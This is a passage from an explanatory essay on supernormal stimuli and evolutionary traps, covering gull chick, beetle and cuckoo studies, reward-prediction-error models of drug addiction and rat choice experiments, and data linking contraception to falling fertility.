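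Later accounts sometimes exaggerate this result. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a jellyfish study, mentions birds that preferred to sit on a gigantic cube. The gulls did strongly prefer larger eggs, but according to the Groningen account they disliked square ones and accepted big eggs only when Baerends had rounded off the corners.

### Gull chicks and the striped rod

A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In Tinbergen's original data from his experiment with cardboard gull heads, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one, although the experiment is the textbook evidence that they prefer red to other colours.

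The biologist Carel ten Cate obtained the original data sheets, which Tinbergen had left in Leiden, according to ten Cate's former doctoral student Machteld (2013). In an essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's published accounts departed further from those sheets over the years. Tinbergen had blamed the result on having shown the red-spotted head more often than the others. He corrected his figures for this but never repeated the experiment.

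In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original heads. The red-spotted head drew the most pecks when they showed all the heads equally often, but not when they showed it more often than the others, because the chicks lost interest in it. This confirmed Tinbergen's guess, though the textbook result had depended on an unchecked correction for about sixty years.

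In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that gull chicks pecked most at a supernormal bill, a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looks very little like a gull. They did not test this preference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did so with a closely related species. She gave 31 chicks, hatched in an incubator about a day earlier, half a minute with each model. They pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, 27% more than the 17.1 times they pecked a realistic head.

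Ross-Smith then added the rod's features one at a time to a model head, in an experiment with other chicks.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over the plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 | |
| Head with a thinner bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Head with a longer bill | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Head with the rod's red colour | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Head with white stripes | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Rod with all four features | 20.9 | 10.5 |

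The separate gains add up to about 11, close to the rod's actual gain of 10.5. The chicks therefore seem to respond to each feature separately and add up the results, whether or not the whole object looks like a parent. If so, an object can score higher than any real bill by combining features that never occur together in one.

The size of the effect varied. The rod drew twice as many pecks as the plain head in this experiment, but in another of Ross-Smith's experiments the chicks pecked the head 20.1 times and the rod 22.0, which is not a significant difference. Nearly all the models in that other experiment shared at least three features with the rod, and she suggests that this raised the chicks' general level of pecking. Exaggeration also increased pecking only up to a point. Rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick drew the most pecks, and thicker ones drew fewer.

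### Where the extra response comes from

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's bill seen from below by a chick crouching in the nest. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of the head, which drew no more pecks than the side view. She found better support for the idea that the rod resembles food. Chicks preferred food items that were thin, red or striped, as worms often are. In earlier studies by others, chicks called at realistic heads but pecked at rods in near silence, as if they recognised the head as a parent but treated the rod as food.

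If that is right, the most famous supernormal stimulus may be a rough imitation of a worm rather than an exaggerated bill, and the chick's response to it may have evolved because it was useful in another setting. Ross-Smith could not rule out the main alternative, that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

The by-product explanation fits the economists' models, in which selection adapts a response only to ancestral conditions. A rule that makes a chick reliably prefer its parent's bill to grass and pebbles may also make it prefer some unfamiliar object to the bill, which does no harm until the chick meets that object. Simple neural network models have produced such hidden preferences without anyone designing them in.

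Learning can have the same effect within one lifetime. Suppose an animal gets food for choosing a circle 4 centimetres wide and nothing for one of 3 centimetres. It may then respond most strongly to a circle of 5 centimetres, which it has never seen. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. It happens because the animal has also learned to avoid the 3-centimetre circle, and the 5-centimetre circle is less similar to that one in size. Some researchers regard peak shift and supernormal responses as essentially the same thing.

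Controlled experiments can identify a cue to within a millimetre or two. They show much less about fitness, because half a minute of pecking at a rod does a chick very little harm, and Ross-Smith found that chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience. The same limit applies to experiments in which rodents press levers for drugs. Researchers have to study animals that live with a substitute to find out whether it reduces the number of descendants they leave.

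### Beetles on bottles

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles in Dongara, Western Australia, trying to mate with discarded stubbies, which are short 375-millilitre beer bottles. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, the males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large and cannot fly.

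Gwynne and Rentz laid four short beer bottles on open ground. Within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and a total of six males mounted the bottles, according to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). None of the males left until the entomologists removed them. Another male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals. According to WGBH's version of the same article, the bottles had long been dry, so beer did not attract the beetles.

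Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from the small bumps on its surface, both of which resemble features of the female. Size may also matter. A caption in Lochman Transparencies' *Jewel Beetle*, which uses the newer species name *Julodimorpha saundersii*, notes that males tend to prefer the biggest females in species whose females are much larger than the males. Males with this preference might be drawn to a bottle because it is larger than any female.

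This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Testing it would require bottles of different colours, with and without bumps, and smaller brown objects for comparison. Nobody offered males a choice between a bottle and a live female, or counted how many females went unmated. A male that stays on a bottle until somebody takes him off must lose chances to mate. But if enough other males find the females, the population may produce as many offspring as before.

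### Lights and lures

Hatchling sea turtles find the water at night by heading for the brighter horizon, which on a dark coast is usually the sea. Lamps behind a beach can lead them inland, where they may dry out or meet predators. A hatchling that never reaches the sea leaves no descendants. Artificial light also kills many insects, but those that circle a lamp until they die may do so because they are disoriented, not because they prefer the lamp.

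Some predators produce substitutes that attract prey. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes tests with *Olindias formosus*, a jellyfish with fluorescent patches on its tentacles. Juvenile rockfish approached the lures strongly and aggressively, which the paper interprets as a supernormal response. Selection can improve a jellyfish's lure whenever brighter ones catch more fish, whereas a bottle resembles a female beetle only by accident.

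### When a mistake is a trap

Animals make mistakes in every environment, so biologists need a way to tell ordinary errors from those caused by a changed environment. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, introduced the idea of an *evolutionary trap*, in which a changed environment causes a once reliable cue to lead animals to a harmful choice. They were thinking of sudden changes made by humans. When the choice is about where to live, they call it an ecological trap.

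Later definitions put more weight on preference. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve the term for the most severe mismatches, in which animals can prefer the worst option because it has the cues that once went with the best one. To show that something is a trap in this sense, researchers need evidence that the cue once predicted fitness, that animals choose the harmful option when a better one is available, and that the choice reduces survival or reproduction.

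A poor habitat is a trap only if animals prefer it to a better one, which excludes many apparent traps. Suppose that birds in a hayfield raise one chick each, while birds in a nearby meadow raise three. If strong birds take the meadow and drive the weak ones into the hayfield, the hayfield isn't a trap, because the weak birds didn't prefer it. If the first birds to arrive in spring settle in the hayfield while both places are empty, it probably is a trap. Even then, counting chicks doesn't show which cue attracted the birds, which might be tall grass or the absence of trees. Field studies can measure the loss of fitness, but they rarely isolate its cause.

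By this standard, the jewel beetle case is a likely evolutionary trap, but nobody has fully demonstrated it. The best evidence that a false cue can reduce a population may come from pest control, where people set such traps deliberately. Robertson et al. (2017) reviewed these traps and found them effective and highly specific to the target species. The designers know which cue they supplied and can check whether the pest declines.

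Schlaepfer and his colleagues point out that a trap can also drive a population to extinction if numbers fall too low before the animals adapt. The outcome depends partly on how much variation is already present. In a hypothetical population of 1,000, a trap halves the number of animals that respond to the cue in each generation, while animals with a variant that makes them ignore the cue increase by 10%. Offspring inherit their parents' type. If 100 animals carry the variant at the start, the population shrinks to about 190 and then recovers. If only 10 carry it, the population falls to about 25, and one bad winter could then wipe it out.

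*How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* presents a model in which a trap is more likely to cause extinction when existing habitat deteriorates than when people add a harmful habitat beside it. One likely reason is that an addition leaves the good habitat in place for animals that still choose it. In the model, rapid evolution also has considerable potential to save populations.

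### Cuckoos and their hosts

Bottles and street lamps are recent, but cuckoos have exploited other birds for long enough for selection to act on the hosts. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of another species. The cuckoo chick usually pushes the host's own eggs or young out of the nest, and the hosts then feed it. The chick is a substitute because it satisfies the hosts' urge to feed begging young but contributes nothing to their fitness.

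Many host species have evolved to recognise a foreign egg and either throw it out or abandon the nest. Cuckoos have in turn evolved eggs that resemble those of their hosts, which makes the hosts more likely to misidentify an egg.

The defence has a price, so time alone does not guarantee that it will evolve. Suppose that a host normally raises four young. If it accepts a cuckoo's egg it raises none, and if it rejects the egg it saves three. But a host that rejects odd-looking eggs also has a one-in-five chance, in a nest without a cuckoo's egg, of throwing out one of its own, which costs it 0.2 young on average. Let π be the share of nests in which a cuckoo lays. Rejection then spreads only if

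3π > 0.2(1 − π)

or when cuckoos use more than about 6% of nests. (All these numbers are invented.) Below that level, selection favours birds that accept every egg, and a few of them will raise cuckoos indefinitely.

Hosts that accept the egg may face a chick with an unusually strong begging signal. Ross-Smith cites research suggesting that the cuckoo chick's large, colourful mouth and intense calls stimulate hosts more than their own young do, though she also notes a study that contradicts this. The 2025 paper *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested the idea on barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. The researchers played recorded cuckoo calls to parent swallows and expected them to bring food more often, but neither sex did. Males brought food less often whichever species had reared the cuckoo, and females did so only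 when the calls came from cuckoos reared by the usual hosts.

The result shows that a call is supernormal only to birds that respond to it with extra feeding, just as the rod's appeal depends on how a gull chick sees it. It does not refute the claim for the cuckoo's regular hosts.

### Black snakes and cane toads

Adaptation to a harmful substitute can also be fast. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* describes how people brought the cane toad from Latin America to Australia in 1935 to control insect pests on crops. Australia had no native toads, and its predators were used to eating frogs. The cane toad looks enough like a frog to attract them, but it is highly poisonous. According to *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey*, cane toads have killed many of the predators that ate them and reduced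 the numbers of several species.

*Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* summarises how red-bellied black snakes became less likely to try to eat toads, and less sensitive to their poison, after the toads arrived. The snakes also became less able to swallow a toad large enough to kill them. Snakes swallow prey whole, so a smaller head relative to the body limits the dose.

Only the reluctance to attack toads is a change in what the snakes want. Tolerance of the poison makes toads less harmful to snakes that still want to eat them, and a smaller gape prevents snakes from swallowing the most dangerous toads. Selection favours any trait that reduces the loss of fitness, so a population can recover its fitness while its original proxy stays largely intact.

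Native species can also respond to an invader by learning rather than evolving, as Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005) discuss in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps*. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, tried to separate the two in Australian rainbow fish, which come across the poisonous tadpoles of cane toads. Fish from waters with toads avoided the tadpoles from the start of the experiment, which looks like an inherited aversion. But fish from waters without toads learned to avoid them after repeated encounters, so wild fish could have learned the aversion the same way.

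Learning is a poor explanation for a snake's smaller gape, although diet during growth might affect it. The cleanest test is to raise young from different populations under the same conditions and see whether they still differ. Biologists have done this with cane toads and found that many of the differences that have arisen between toads in different parts of Australia are heritable. Several decades are therefore enough for measurable evolution in an animal like the cane toad. If a black snake generation takes about three years, the snakes have had about thirty generations since 1935.

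How quickly a population adapts to a substitute depends on how much the substitute reduces survival or reproduction. In the simplest model of inheritance, the ratio of animals with a protective variant to those without it grows each generation by a factor equal to their relative fitness. For the variant to rise from 1% of the population to 50%, that ratio must grow 99-fold. This takes about 7 generations if animals with the variant leave twice as many offspring as the rest, as they might where toads kill half of the unprotected snakes before they breed. With a 5% advantage it takes about 94 generations, which for humans would be more than 2,000 years. Any recent selection on human traits is therefore likely to show up only as small shifts in genetic data.

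## Evidence on addictive drugs from the laboratory and from users

The bottles, eggs and rods in the animal studies imitate things an animal would normally meet, whereas addictive drugs act on the brain chemistry that an animal uses to learn what to repeat. Cocaine, for instance, blocks the reabsorption of dopamine, a chemical messenger between brain cells, so more of it stays active. The extra dopamine might distort the animal's choices.

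### The reward prediction error

A *reward prediction error* is the gap between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In its simplest form,

δ = R − V

where R is the reward received, V is the reward expected and δ is the error. After each reward the animal adjusts its expectation:

new V = old V + ηδ

where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the reward was better than expected, V rises and the animal becomes more willing to repeat the action. Once V matches the reward, δ is zero and learning stops.

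Dopamine cells seem to signal this error. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that the cells fire in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly gets fruit juice. After the monkey has learned that a cue comes before the juice, the cells fire at the cue instead, and they pause if the juice fails to arrive. The neuroscientist David Redish recounts in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) how Read Montague and colleagues recognised this pattern in 1996. Computer scientists already had a method of reinforcement learning in which δ behaves the same way. Its full formula is

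δ = γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(current)

V(current) is the value of the situation the animal is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it is entering. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward that comes after a delay d. A tone that leads to juice acquires a high value, so hearing it unexpectedly produces an error before any juice arrives.

With food, the error shrinks as the animal learns. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that a drug that raises dopamine directly could prevent this. He added a drug-induced surge, D, that learning cannot cancel. In the simple case,

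δ = R − V + D or D, whichever is larger

Suppose that food and a drug each give a reward of 1, that the drug adds a surge of 0.1, and that the learning rate is 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

| Times taken | Expected value of the food | Expected value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| 44 | 1.00 | 3.03 |

The food's value settles at 1, which is what the food is worth. The drug's value passes 1 at the fourth dose and then rises by 0.05 with each further dose, because δ never falls below 0.1.

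This result depends entirely on the floor under δ. If the drug merely added 0.1 to the ordinary error, δ would reach zero when V reached 1.1, and the animal would overvalue the drug by only a tenth. There is plenty of evidence that drugs raise dopamine, so the model most needs a test of whether learning can cancel the rise.

Redish himself thought unlimited growth highly unlikely, because the body compensates for repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose in a simulation, the values stayed finite and the other results were similar. He also did not claim that an addicted animal always picks the drug. In his simulations, the agent still chose a large enough alternative over the drug, but the alternative had to be larger once the agent had more experience with the drug.

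If the model is right, a drug is a more troublesome substitute than saccharin because it corrupts the signal an animal uses to learn the drug's value. An animal that drinks saccharin can still learn exactly how good it tastes.

### Tests of the model

The model makes an unusual prediction about *blocking*. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the food. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. If a drug always produces an error, a rat that gets the drug instead of food should learn about the light too. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007. Redish reports that their rats showed normal blocking, contrary to the model's prediction.

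Marks and colleagues also found evidence against the model in 2010. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then took one lever away and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, even a small dose should have raised the value of the remaining lever, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction.

Redish responds that most animals that take drugs do not become addicted, so average results may hide a few rats to which the model applies. Jaffe and colleagues (2014) looked for such animals in an experiment with nicotine. All of their rats showed blocking with food. Most also showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. This supports the model, but only in a minority of rats and with a different drug from the earlier test. Redish acknowledged in 2021 that it was still unknown whether the rats that overvalue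 cocaine in other experiments also fail to show blocking.

The model also predicts two surges of dopamine in a trained animal, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers have measured both in rats taking cocaine. A later study found that the two surges occurred in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, so the system is more complicated than a single error signal. The review *Disordered gambling* describes the results of tests in humans as more ambiguous.

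Gambling is a further difficulty, because people can become addicted to it without taking a drug. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) suggests that unpredictable rewards may work like drugs, since a gambler can't predict each win and the prediction error never settles at zero. But losses produce errors too, and these should lower the value of gambling as wins raise it, keeping it near the true average, which in a casino is a loss. Redish and colleagues addressed this in a 2007 model that treats wins and losses differently. A simulated gambler learns from a win that the game is valuable, but takes a loss as a sign that the situation was a different one, so the loss does less to reduce the game's value.

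Even for drugs, a false error signal is probably only one of several causes. With practice, an animal's behaviour often turns into habit. A rat that has pressed a lever for cheese only a few times will stop if an experimenter makes cheese nauseating, but a rat with long practice keeps pressing. Several drugs seem to make habits form faster. Redish points out that habit can't be the whole explanation either, because somebody who robs a shop to pay for drugs is carrying out a plan. False beliefs can also lead to drug use. A teenager who smokes because he wrongly thinks it will attract girls may have a brain that learns perfectly well from rewards.

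### Wanting and liking

An animal may work for a drug without enjoying it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson tested the link between dopamine and pleasure by watching rats' faces, which show pleasure and disgust. Changing dopamine affected how strongly rewards reinforced the rats' behaviour but not their expressions of pleasure, which did change when the brain's opioid signals were altered. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives *wanting*, a reward's pull on behaviour, which is separate from *liking*, the pleasure the reward gives.

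In Redish's model, the value V is closer to wanting than to liking, and the prediction error δ does not measure pleasure. A drug can therefore make someone seek it more without making them feel better, and it need not satisfy any desire they would recognise as their own. This could also explain why some people want a drug badly, get little enjoyment from it and sincerely say they would like to stop.

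Such people are not necessarily helpless. In *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, Holton and Berridge (2014) compare the dopamine system to the perceptual system. They argue that people can't do much to control either system directly, but can still control some of its effects on their actions.

### Unlimited access

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to stimulate their own brains. They implanted an electrode in each rat and gave it a lever that sent a brief current through the electrode, as a direct substitute for a natural reward. When the electrode was in certain parts of the brain, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. According to Redish, animals will stimulate such sites even to the point of avoiding many other rewards. In later studies, people reported that the most reinforcing stimulation was not always the most pleasant.

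In a study published in 1985, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise gave rats unlimited access to intravenous cocaine or heroin. Within 30 days, 90% of the rats on cocaine and 36% of the rats on heroin had died. According to *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin* (1985), a newspaper report on the study, the rats on heroin kept grooming and maintained their weight, while those on cocaine tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight.

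A substitute can therefore kill most of the animals that have free access to it, at least under these conditions. The rats could receive a pure drug straight into a vein at any hour. Bozarth and Wise noted that their cocaine was purer than street cocaine, which could explain some of the deaths. The review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* raises the broader problem that most experiments of this type offer an animal little besides the drug.

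### Drugs against other rewards

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats a choice between two levers. One delivered 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats sampled both levers twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart, in which taking one reward meant giving up the other. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred saccharin. In the main group of 43 rats, which had never had either reward, the preference was clear by the second day.

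Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the preference for saccharin. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions. They also delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, while cocaine took about six seconds to act, and increased the number of lever presses required for each reward from two to eight. The rats still preferred saccharin. So did 11 rats that had previously had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, during which their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams.

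The rats in this experiment chose between two substitutes, though they also preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that intense sweetness is a supernormal stimulus for a sense of taste that evolved where sugar was scarce. The rats' choice therefore isn't evidence that animals prefer what serves their fitness, but it does count against the idea that animals will prefer a drug with a direct effect on dopamine to any reward that comes through the senses.

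Other experiments seem to give the opposite result. Experimenters can require twice as many lever presses for each reward as for the one before, so that the eleventh takes 1,024. In this test, rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin. Redish thinks that the two tests probably engage different decision systems, with habit controlling how hard the rats work and planning controlling which reward they choose.

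*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers a simpler explanation, which is that cocaine is a stimulant and its buildup in a rat's body may be enough to make the rat press more. When the researchers imposed a ten-minute wait after each reward, long enough for the stimulant effect to wear off, rats worked much less for cocaine, and only about as hard as they did for sweet water. This explains much of the contradiction but not all of it, because rats that have to choose between the two still prefer sweet water by a wide margin.

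*Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) found a different result when rats were given a similar choice between heroin and saccharin. The share that preferred heroin rose from 11% to 51% as their past use increased, and the increase persisted after they had recovered from withdrawal. With cocaine, the share stayed at about 15% however much the rats had taken. Redish's model predicts that preference for a drug grows with experience, as it did for heroin, but he based the model on cocaine, for which these experiments found no such growth.

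Rats will also give up drugs for company. Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues (2018) developed a test in which a rat can work for either an intravenous drug or access to another rat. The rats first lived in pairs, then one rat in each pair learned to work for the rewards while the other served as its partner (*The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*). In a later cocaine study by Venniro's group, summarised in *What does a dollar mean to you* (2025), every rat chose the partner every time unless the researchers considerably delayed the contact or attached a punishment to it.

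Social contact probably competes with drugs partly because both act on some of the same circuits. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026), rats worked to stimulate the neurons previously activated by contact with young rats, much as Olds and Milner's rats had worked for electric current.

Alcohol is an exception. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports that rats of a common laboratory strain chose alcohol almost every time, regardless of their sex, whether they lived alone or in groups, how familiar the partner was, or how long the contact lasted. Another laboratory independently found the same preference. Nobody has explained it, though the earlier studies gave drugs by a different route, which may account for the difference.

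Living with companions differs from choosing between a companion and a drug. Some earlier researchers had compared how much morphine solution rats drank when they lived alone and in groups. Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989) pointed out in *Influence of housing conditions on the acquisition of intravenous heroin and cocaine* that a dominant rat can keep the others away from the drinking tube, so a group may drink little even if most of its members want the drug.

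Alternative rewards also affect whether people choose drugs. Redish cites research in which people chose cocaine less often when the alternative was a larger sum of money. Some treatment programmes apply the same principle by giving vouchers to patients who stay off drugs, with partial success.

In these experiments, the earlier suggestion that having many proxies limits the harm from any one substitute holds up well for cocaine in rats, provided that the alternative is immediate and attractive. It holds up much less well for alcohol, and for heroin after heavy use. The damage a drug does in a human population must therefore depend partly on what alternatives people have, and the death rate of rats alone with a drug is a poor guide to it.

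### New drugs or old toxins

In 1997, Berridge and the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse offered an influential evolutionary explanation of addiction. They argued that pure drugs, and direct routes into the body such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. These drugs bypass the senses and judgements that normally control reward, and falsely signal a benefit to fitness. Researchers often describe this by saying that drugs "hijack" the brain.

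Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, object that the most common drugs are not new. Nicotine, cocaine and the opiates are plant toxins, which evolved because they deter animals from eating the plant. They cite the cytochrome P450 enzymes, which help the liver break down toxins, as evidence that human ancestors were exposed to such toxins. Selection has preserved the function of the genes for these enzymes and changed some of them in particular human populations, which suggests that the exposure continued until recently. It is therefore puzzling that the human brain finds substances that evolved as deterrents rewarding.

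Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, argue that human bodies correctly identify drugs as toxins, and that the brain evolved to regulate how much of them people take, to get the benefits with the least harm. Because many plant toxins can damage a developing body, they expect children to avoid drugs, and women of childbearing age to do so to a lesser extent. This would explain why drug use usually begins in adolescence and is more common among men.

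The genetic evidence makes a drug-free past implausible. It is much weaker evidence that people evolved to seek toxins out, because any animal that eats plants needs enzymes to break down the toxins it swallows by accident. One would also expect the differences by age and sex if parents and social rules keep drugs from children and discourage women from using them.

Defenders of the mismatch explanation can also accept that the plants are old. *Sugar Addiction* accepts that chewing coca or tobacco leaves may have helped people in the Americas cope with fatigue and find food. It attributes the mismatch to later processing, which made such drugs far more potent. Injected cocaine has its peak effect on brain chemistry within 4 to 20 seconds, according to Lenoir and colleagues, and chewing leaves cannot deliver the drug that fast.

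Bozarth and Wise's results with rats support this reply. Other research has found that rats adjust how often they press to the size of each dose, as if to keep a steady level of the drug in their bodies. That looks like the regulation Hagen and colleagues have in mind, but most of Bozarth and Wise's rats with unlimited intravenous cocaine died despite any such regulation. *Reframing the science and policy of nicotine, illegal drugs and alcohol*, which presents the conclusions of the ALICE RAP research project, combines the two positions, holding that humans have an evolved predisposition to seek drugs and that comparisons of the risks of different drugs should be based on potency and exposure.

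The remaining disagreement is whether the original attraction to weak plant drugs was an adaptation or an accident. Either way, concentrated drugs can exploit it, just as refined sugar exploits the taste for ripe fruit.

### Deaths, births and fitness

As with sugar, addiction counts as a mismatch only if it lowers fitness. An addicted person who dies at 25 never has most of the children they might have had. Addiction therefore very likely lowers fitness, but it is much harder to establish by how much.

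Drug Policy Facts' *Overdose and Overdose Mortality* quotes research that found rising rates of fatal overdose involving cocaine together with opioids. It also shows that deaths are difficult to attribute to one drug. People who use cocaine commonly use other drugs too, and it is unclear how far stimulant overdoses result from stronger supplies, contamination with synthetic opioids, or the cumulative effects of long use.

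Even perfect records of deaths would not be enough to measure the loss of fitness, because many deaths come after a woman has had some or most of her children. Suppose that women have two children on average, with births spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 40, and that becoming addicted at 25 adds a 2% risk of death each year. About 26% of the addicted women would die of the addiction before they reached 40, but the average loss across all the addicted women would be only about 0.2 births, a tenth of the usual two.

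The average loss depends heavily on how addiction affects the birth rate of the women who survive. If addiction lowers their birth rate by a third, the loss triples to about 0.6 births. If it raises their birth rate by 15%, perhaps because they use contraception less reliably, the extra births make up for those lost through deaths, and the average loss is zero.

Data on users' childbearing are therefore at least as important as data on their deaths, and they are more open to confounding. People who become addicted differ from others before they take a drug. Poverty, childhood trauma and mental illness all make addiction more likely, and each can affect how many children someone has. Redish notes that addicted people discount future rewards unusually fast. A person who gives little weight to the future may be more likely to try heroin, to die in a car crash and to have an unplanned child at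 nineteen. A simple comparison of users with non-users would make both the crash and the child look like effects of heroin.

Causation can also run in the other direction. If becoming a parent leads some users to stop, those still addicted at 35 will have fewer children on average, even if the drug had no effect on anyone's fertility.

Comparing users with their siblings would deal with some of this, because siblings share many gene variants and much of their upbringing, but they could still differ in illness or impatience. A sudden change in the drug supply would be more informative. If fentanyl reached some regions years before others, researchers could check whether births to young adults fell first in the regions it reached first. This would require that birth rates in the earlier and later regions had been moving in parallel before fentanyl arrived. A full estimate would also have to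 include whether users' children survive and have children themselves, since a parent's addiction may affect both.

The effect on a whole population is smaller than the effect on addicted people, because only a small proportion of those who take drugs lose control of their use. In another hypothetical example, if 1% of people became addicted and had 10% fewer births, the population would have 0.1% fewer births. A gene variant that halved the risk of addiction would then carry an advantage of about 0.05%. Under the simple model of inheritance applied earlier to toads and snakes, the variant would take more than 9,000 generations to rise from 1% of the population to 50%. Addiction could therefore be disastrous for the people who have it and still put very little selective pressure on the brain systems that make it possible.

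## Population data and trials on contraception and low fertility

Contraception could reduce fitness far more than drugs do, because hundreds of millions of people use it. A common explanation for low birth rates is that people still want sex, but contraception prevents the births that used to follow. If this is the main cause, births should start to fall only after contraception becomes available, and making it free should reduce them further. Researchers can check both predictions using historical records and randomised trials.

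### Current fertility and contraceptive use

Demographers usually measure births with the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she gave birth at the current rate for women of that age. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), the global rate fell from around 5 in the 1960s to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024. Where few people die young, a rate of about 2.1 keeps a population constant in the long run. More than half of all countries, with over two thirds of the world's people, are now below this *replacement level*. China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine are below 1.

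Fertility in the world as a whole may now be below replacement level too. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the UN's estimates miss recent declines in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they put the global fertility rate for 2026 at 2.19 or less, just under their estimate of 2.20 for global replacement. They acknowledge that measurement error could explain such a small difference.

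Contraceptive use has grown as fertility has fallen. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) counts 871 million users of modern methods in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994. These methods include the pill, injections, implants, condoms and sterilisation.

Most of this increase reflects a larger number of women who want to avoid pregnancy. In 1994 about 70% of such women used a modern method, which implies that about 790 million women wanted to avoid pregnancy. By 2024 the share was nearly 78% and the total was about 1.12 billion. If the share had stayed at 70%, the number of users would still have risen to about 780 million, a rise roughly 70% as large as the actual one. Population growth accounts for some of this, but UN DESA notes that women now also want to avoid pregnancy for longer periods of their lives. Better supply can't explain that change unless easy access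 to contraception also makes people want fewer children.

A fall in births can overstate the loss of fitness, which depends on how many children grow up and reproduce. When deaths in childhood are very rare, a woman who has three children leaves as many survivors as one who had six and lost half of them. Better survival can't compensate once couples average fewer than two children, because each generation is then smaller than the last even if every child lives.

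Postponed births can also make the total fertility rate misleading. If every woman has two children but the average age at which women give birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the rate is 1.8, because some births move into later years. Women in low-fertility countries have been having children later, but postponement can't account for the lowest rates. To turn a true figure of 2 into a measured figure of 1, the average age would have to rise by half a year every year, or 15 years since 1994.

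### Europe before the pill

The *demographic transition* is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. According to the United Nations, birth rates in Europe and North America began to fall in the nineteenth century and kept falling until the early or middle twentieth. The United States approved the first contraceptive pill only in 1960. Rubber condoms had been on sale for about a century by then, but couples relied heavily on older methods, especially withdrawal, abstinence and abortion.

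The pill therefore can't have caused the original decline. Contraception in a broader sense could have, because withdrawal also separates sex from conception. But withdrawal makes sex less pleasurable and takes self-control, so couples who practised it must have had a strong reason to avoid another child. They gave up some sexual pleasure to have fewer births, and couples who abstained gave up sex itself, whereas in the common account lost births are a side effect of the pursuit of sex.

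Contraception is also only one of several direct influences on the number of births. The United Nations lists four others: marriage and similar unions, temporary infertility after a birth, permanent infertility, and abortion. If people marry five years later, births can fall without any change in contraceptive use.

A built-in taste for sex, as in the economists' models, doesn't explain why couples want to avoid births. The difference a better contraceptive can make depends on how strongly they want to avoid births.

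### Supply and desired family size

Let W be the strength of a couple's wish to avoid a birth at a particular time, and let K be everything that contraception costs them, including money, travel, side effects, lost pleasure and arguments. If they want a child, W is negative. They use contraception if

W > K

Reducing K, the burden of using contraception, changes the behaviour only of couples whose W lies between the new K and the old one. Suppose 60 couples in a village have a W below 1, 10 between 1 and 5, and 30 above 5. Cutting K from 5 to 1 then adds only 10 users, because the 30 already used contraception and the 60 still don't think it worthwhile. Many couples in nineteenth-century Europe must have had a high W, since they used withdrawal despite its high K.

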